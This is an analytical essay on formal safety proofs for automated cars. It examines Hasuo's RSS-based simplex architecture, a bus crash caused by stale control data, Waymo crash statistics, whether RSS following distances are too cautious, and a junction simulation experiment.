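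The control software normally read a new target position every tenth of a second. Because of a design flaw, it read one that had been in memory for 22 seconds, and the bus steered sharply back toward it. A limiter that blocked sharp steering at around 30 km/h did not act at 20 km/h. The software then planned a path without accounting for the wheels being turned about 25 degrees to the left. The collision-avoidance function did not brake because there was no tree on the planned path. The flaw had been there since development, and investigators later reproduced it in simulation.

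Hasuo's proofs assume that a car carries out the proper response as written and that its decision module knows how the car is moving. A simplex architecture would not have helped if its decision module had relied on the same faulty information about the bus's path. In a follow-up that December, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government asked the operator for time stamps on the control data, a limit on sharp steering at low speed, and a separate braking system with its own cameras or lasers. This braking system resembles a baseline controller, but it senses the road independently of the software it corrects. Hasuo's safety argument also depends on that independence, but his rules do not provide it.

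### Situations that no rule covers

Hasuo names two obstacles to proving that an entire automated car is safe: the complexity of its controller and the need for a rule that applies at every moment. Even a simple scenario takes a nontrivial proof, and the number of scenarios is huge.

Hasuo offers the simplex architecture as a "workaround" (his quotation marks) for both problems. It removes the first by keeping the complex controller out of the proof. On the second, he replies that rules proved for an incomplete list of scenarios still protect the car in those scenarios, and that they stay valid as more are added.

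The first reply is reasonable, since a car with ten good rules is probably safer than the same car with none. But where no rule applies, Hasuo lets the advanced controller "do its best", so the unproved software drives alone. This is likely to happen in unusual situations, because people write rules for common scenarios first, and those are also the situations where machine-learned software has had the least training. Koopman and colleagues prefer a different default, in which a car outside its defined conditions normally switches to a defensive manoeuvre such as stopping. This default is also unproved, and it may be dangerous on a motorway, but it doesn't rely on the advanced controller in the conditions that suit it least.

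Telling whether a rule applies is also harder than it looks. The proof of the car-following rule assumes that there are only two cars, both in one lane. At a junction, the rule's condition can be true of the car ahead while a third car approaches from the side. Hasuo's theorem about whole journeys requires only that some RSS condition on the list be true at each moment, so each condition must include the requirement that nothing outside its scenario matters. The car can establish this only through its perception, so the problem of undetected objects arises again.

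The claim that proved rules last for ever needs two qualifications. First, Hasuo notes that the existing proofs of RSS rules were written by hand and that human errors are easy to imagine in complex scenarios, so he wants to use proof assistants, programs that check each step. Second, the number of proved rules is a poor measure of how many driving situations they cover. Even a hundred rules for motorways would not help in a car park, and a new kind of vehicle can create scenarios faster than people can prove rules for them.

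Lists of scenarios to work through already exist. Hasuo cites a Mobileye case study that applied RSS to the US road-safety regulator's pre-crash scenarios. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024), which Hasuo co-wrote, takes hazardous situations from an international standard for evaluating automated driving and writes them as formulas in temporal logic, which can express the order and timing of events. The formulas use the RSS distance as a building block.

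Such formulas remove ambiguity, and a computer can use them to check whether a recorded drive contains a given hazard. But even a proof that the formulas capture every scenario in the standard would not show that the standard covers every hazard on the road. Turning a formula into an RSS rule also requires a proper response and a proof that the response works.

Carmakers could have cars with Hasuo's architecture record how much of their driving time isn't covered by any rule, and what happens during that time.

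### Crash statistics as rival evidence

Statistics from public roads have an advantage over the proofs because they include the effects of sensor errors, worn brakes, software faults and situations that nobody foresaw. The best recent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. US rules then required companies to report even tiny scrapes involving automated cars, so the researchers read each report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

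Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower overall, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

Hasuo's objection that a crash rate does not explain why the next mile should be safe still applies. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other companies or new locations, and that beating human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, does not by itself make a car "safe". Human drivers in the study were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a car that was no safer would still have had roughly a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.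 Waymo's record of zero fatal crashes is therefore weak evidence that its cars are involved in fewer of them than human drivers are. A proof can add the most for very rare, very serious events like these.

Still, the study is much stronger evidence about a complete car in ordinary use than any proof that assumes the sensors and brakes work. It also indicates which rules would be most useful. Only two of the 64 crashes were two-vehicle collisions in which a Waymo car ran into the back of the other vehicle, the type that the car-following rule prevents. In 13, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which the weak guarantee for pulling over assumes will not happen. Another 23 were side-on or angled collisions, many of them probably at junctions, where Hasuo's group has proved far less than for cars in a single lane.

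## Whether provably safe cars drive too cautiously

A car needs a longer gap to stay safe against harder braking by the car in front. In the car-following example, with both cars at 20 m/s, the required gap is 34.1 m if the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the carmaker assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the gap drops to 25.8 m, because the front car then takes 33.3 m to stop instead of 25 m. But if the front car does brake at 8 m/s², this gap is 8.3 m too short, and the subject vehicle, braking at its prescribed 4 m/s², hits the front car at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

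If every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required distance, one lane carries about 1,840 cars an hour with the larger gap and 2,340 with the smaller one. The larger gap also grows faster than speed. It equals 1.7 seconds of driving at 20 m/s and 2.3 seconds, or 69.9 m, at 30 m/s.

About 25 m of the 34.1 m is needed because the subject vehicle brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The response time of 0.3 s accounts for only about 9 m. If the subject vehicle also braked at 8 m/s², 7.6 m would be enough, but the proof would then depend on that vehicle having as much grip as the front car, and the driver behind would have to stop just as abruptly.

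A large gap also encourages other drivers to cut in. If a car moves in 15 m ahead at the same 20 m/s (72 km/h) and holds that speed, the subject vehicle has to slow to about 59 km/h before its gap is long enough again. In dense traffic this could happen repeatedly.

### RSS distances and real driving

Researchers have mostly criticized RSS in general for being too cautious, but the criticism also applies to Hasuo's car-following and pull-over rules, which use the same distance formula. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) note that RSS makes cars follow at a considerable distance, which reduces traffic efficiency, and propose a more efficient version for adaptive cruise control.

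A car that leaves smaller gaps can still be at least as safe as a human driver. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines a modified RSS, which leaves smaller gaps than the original, with two automatic speed controllers and compares the results with human drivers in safety-critical events. For most events, the average minimum time to collision, meaning the time until two cars would touch if neither changed speed, rose from 1.65 s to 4.08 s with one controller and from 1.53 s to 3.44 s with the other. RSS made at least 80% of the events less severe. A companion paper, Hassanin, Wang and Wu's *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios*, gives the figure as 88% and reports higher average speeds with the modified version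 than with the original.

These results suggest that a car could keep somewhat shorter distances than the original ones and still be safer than a human driver in such events. They are weaker evidence about ordinary driving, because in each event a human driver was already in trouble, and almost any attentive controller would do better.

Other researchers have fitted the constants to recorded driving. Xu, Wang and colleagues did this for car-following in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*. Hasuo took his sample values from an earlier paper by three of these researchers, so the 34.1 m gap comes from research on real driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (2021) presents a way to fit the constants without many recorded collisions and evaluates it on traffic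 in Los Angeles. Königshof, Oboril and colleagues (2022) studied the choice of constants for overtaking, where a car has to balance safety against progress, in *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways*.

One problem with fitting the constants to human behaviour is that many people drive too close to the car ahead. According to UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, insufficient distance accounted for 6,971 of the 23,190 driving errors recorded on German motorways in 2022. Its share rose from 20% in 2010 to 30% in 2022, and it replaced inappropriate speed as the main cause of accidents. A car that keeps a longer distance than the drivers around it is therefore not necessarily too cautious. Data on human driving is more useful for estimating how hard cars brake than for deciding how much distance they should keep.

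Newer papers still describe RSS as cautious, but don't always consider this a fault. *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for predicting how vehicles will move, calls RSS a "conservative safety baseline" and suggests that future systems could adjust its constants while driving. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing automated cars, treats this caution as desirable for guarantees on the road but unhelpful for its tests, because RSS labels many avoidable near-crashes as unsafe. It instead uses a formula that assumes cars react instantly and brake as hard as they physically can. Under that formula, two cars at the same speed with equally good brakes need practically no gap, which is a useful lower limit but not one that a real car could drive by.

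The fairest comparison is between methods that are equally safe. Pruekprasert and Nakadai (2025), in *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors*, made one for aircraft flying in single file through a 5 km corridor. Pruekprasert is also a coauthor of GA-RSS. They warn that the effect of RSS on traffic flow "is not guaranteed", and compared it with fixed distances in 1,000 simulations per method. In a second set of simulations, the first aircraft braked sharply for ten seconds and broke the corridor's minimum speed limit. The results for eight aircraft were:

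| Spacing | Time until the last aircraft left, normal traffic | Runs with a collision after sharp braking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 200 m | 142 s | 23.2% |
| Fixed, 800 m | 191 s | 18.5% |
| Fixed, 1,200 m | 226 s | 0% |
| RSS | 191 s | 0% |

RSS was much slower than the 200 m spacing, but faster than the only fixed spacing that also prevented every collision. It was faster than that spacing because its distance depends on speed, so it does not need one distance large enough for all cases. The simulations do not show how RSS performs in lane changes or at junctions, but the car-following rule works in the same way on a road. The result is a good reason not to call RSS wasteful just because another method leaves smaller gaps.

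### More permissive rules

Hasuo accepts much of the criticism, conceding that proper responses "may be quite harsh" for comfort and fuel efficiency, that RSS rules can sacrifice progress, and that the rules would be more useful if they were more permissive. The harshness may depend on the constants used in the rules. In *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) calibrated RSS for conflicts between cars and pedestrians, and it drove more safely and smoothly than both human drivers and automatic emergency braking.

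The simplex architecture helps reduce harsh braking because the advanced controller drives as long as the RSS condition holds, and a good one would slow down gently before the baseline controller has to take over. It doesn't reduce the gaps, however, because the advanced controller has to keep them to stay in control.

To address the gaps, Hasuo points to several extensions of RSS, including RSS+, which Oboril and Scholl proposed in 2021. He describes RSS+ as adjusting the balance between safety and other aims in advance. Eberhart and colleagues describe it as an extra layer for cases where the original assumptions fail, and note that, unlike their own fallback design, it has not been formally verified. RSS+ may make a car more useful, but the adjusted rules would need their own proof to carry the same guarantee.

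Another way to make RSS less cautious is to allow swerving as well as braking, which de Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki proposed in 2020. If we ignore response time, a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. If it instead accelerates sideways at 4 m/s², it moves 2 m to the side in one second while travelling only 20 m forward. The RSS condition can therefore be much weaker if there is free space beside the car.

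Hasuo also suggests adapting the rules to local driving and taking turn signals into account. If the subject vehicle is signalling, other drivers have more reason to expect it to move over, so the rule could require more of them. But the subject vehicle would have to make sure they have noticed the signal.

Swerving is the most promising of these ideas, because the car can check whether the space beside it is free. A car that relies on a turn signal or on gentle local braking habits can keep a smaller gap only by trusting other drivers more. If that trust is mistaken, the effect is the same as assuming the front car brakes at 6 m/s² when it brakes at 8. Calibrating the values to local driving is still worthwhile where the present ones are guesses. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, calls the constants "not yet defined and open for discussion/regulation"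 and leaves them adjustable.

### Two demonstrations of bolder driving

In his 2023 slides, Hasuo argues that a proof can permit bolder driving, asking "who says safe ADVs are conservative and boring?" (ADVs are automated driving vehicles). HotHardware's *Intel Says Aggressive A-Hole Self-Driving Cars Could Help Improve Traffic Safety* reports that Intel and Mobileye have made a similar claim for RSS itself, arguing that a car that can calculate a safe gap precisely need not hesitate to use it.

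Hasuo's evidence is two simulations of the pull-over scenario, each with the same advanced controller under three different safeguards:

| Safeguard | First simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cut in dangerously | Reached the shoulder safely but slowly |
| Original RSS rule | Did not reach the shoulder | Reached the shoulder safely but slowly |
| GA-RSS rule | Braked, merged behind the other vehicle and reached the shoulder | Accelerated, merged in front of the other vehicle and reached the shoulder |

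In the second simulation, the original rule gives the car no reason to speed up, because it checks only whether the car is far enough from the vehicles ahead. The GA-RSS rule covers the whole manoeuvre, so the car can establish in advance that it has room to accelerate, merge and still stop at its target, which gives it grounds to choose the faster plan.

One such run refutes the claim that a car with a proved safeguard is always slower than the same car without one. It can't show how often the safeguard saves time, or how much, and the slides give no travel times. The comparison also depends on the advanced controller, which was slow even without a safeguard. A better planner might have merged in front without one. The bold plan also works only while the other vehicles hold a constant speed.

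A convincing test would start from many randomly chosen positions in light and heavy traffic, let the other vehicles change speed, and compare travel times under all three safeguards. Eberhart and colleagues reported whether the car reached its stopping place in their simulations, but not how long it took.

### The intersection experiment

The best evidence that one of Hasuo's rules is not too cautious comes from a junction. Junctions need their own rules. Haydon and colleagues cite a study in which the autopilot of the driving simulator CARLA behaved dangerously at a junction despite an RSS safeguard, because the safeguard contained essentially only the car-following rule.

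Their own experiment on turning right across the path of an oncoming car used 2,916 starting states. In each state, each car starts at one of nine distances between 5 and 45 m from the centre of the area where their paths cross, and at one of six speeds between 3 and 18 m/s. The subject vehicle always carries out the same proper response, continuing for 0.3 s and then braking at 5 m/s². The oncoming car has eight possible behaviours, ranging from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s².

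No state that met the RSS condition led to a collision, while 558 of the 620 that failed it led to one in at least one run. The condition therefore rejected 100% of the dangerous states (its recall), and 90% of the states it rejected were dangerous (its precision). It also rejected 62 of the 2,358 states that were safe in the simulator, or 2.6%. Haydon and colleagues conclude that the condition is "not overly conservative".

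That conclusion about the derivation is fair. The team's algorithm has to account for the fastest and the slowest possible oncoming car, and it could easily have produced a safe but far too restrictive condition. The 90% may even be too low, since some of the 62 states could be dangerous under a behaviour the team did not simulate, such as speeding up and then braking.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the car would drive normally. A state counts as dangerous if even one of the eight behaviours leads to a collision, however unlikely that behaviour is. If the only collision happens when the oncoming driver brakes hard for no reason, a human driver might sensibly go ahead, but the experiment counts refusing to go as correct. Critics of RSS object to this kind of worst-case caution, which the 90% figure does not measure.

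The precision also depends on which states the team included, and some are easy to judge. For example, a car at 18 m/s needs almost 38 m to stop, so if it starts 5 m from the crossing, it cannot stop before it. The precision rises each time the condition rejects an obviously dangerous state like this one, but the difficult decisions on a real road concern states close to the limit.

The simulator also has only two cars, both with perfect sensing, and is built on the same assumption as the proof, that the oncoming driver brakes for a car in the way. If real drivers react later, more of the states that the condition accepts are dangerous, and the condition is not cautious enough. Sensor errors would require larger margins and make the car more cautious than in the experiment.

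Testing only braking has the opposite effect. Haydon and colleagues point out that a state in which braking fails may still be safe if the car accelerates out of the junction, so a car with proved rules for both responses could accept more states than this experiment suggests. But because the subject vehicle brakes in every run, the experiment cannot measure how long a car that follows the rule would wait to turn at a busy junction.
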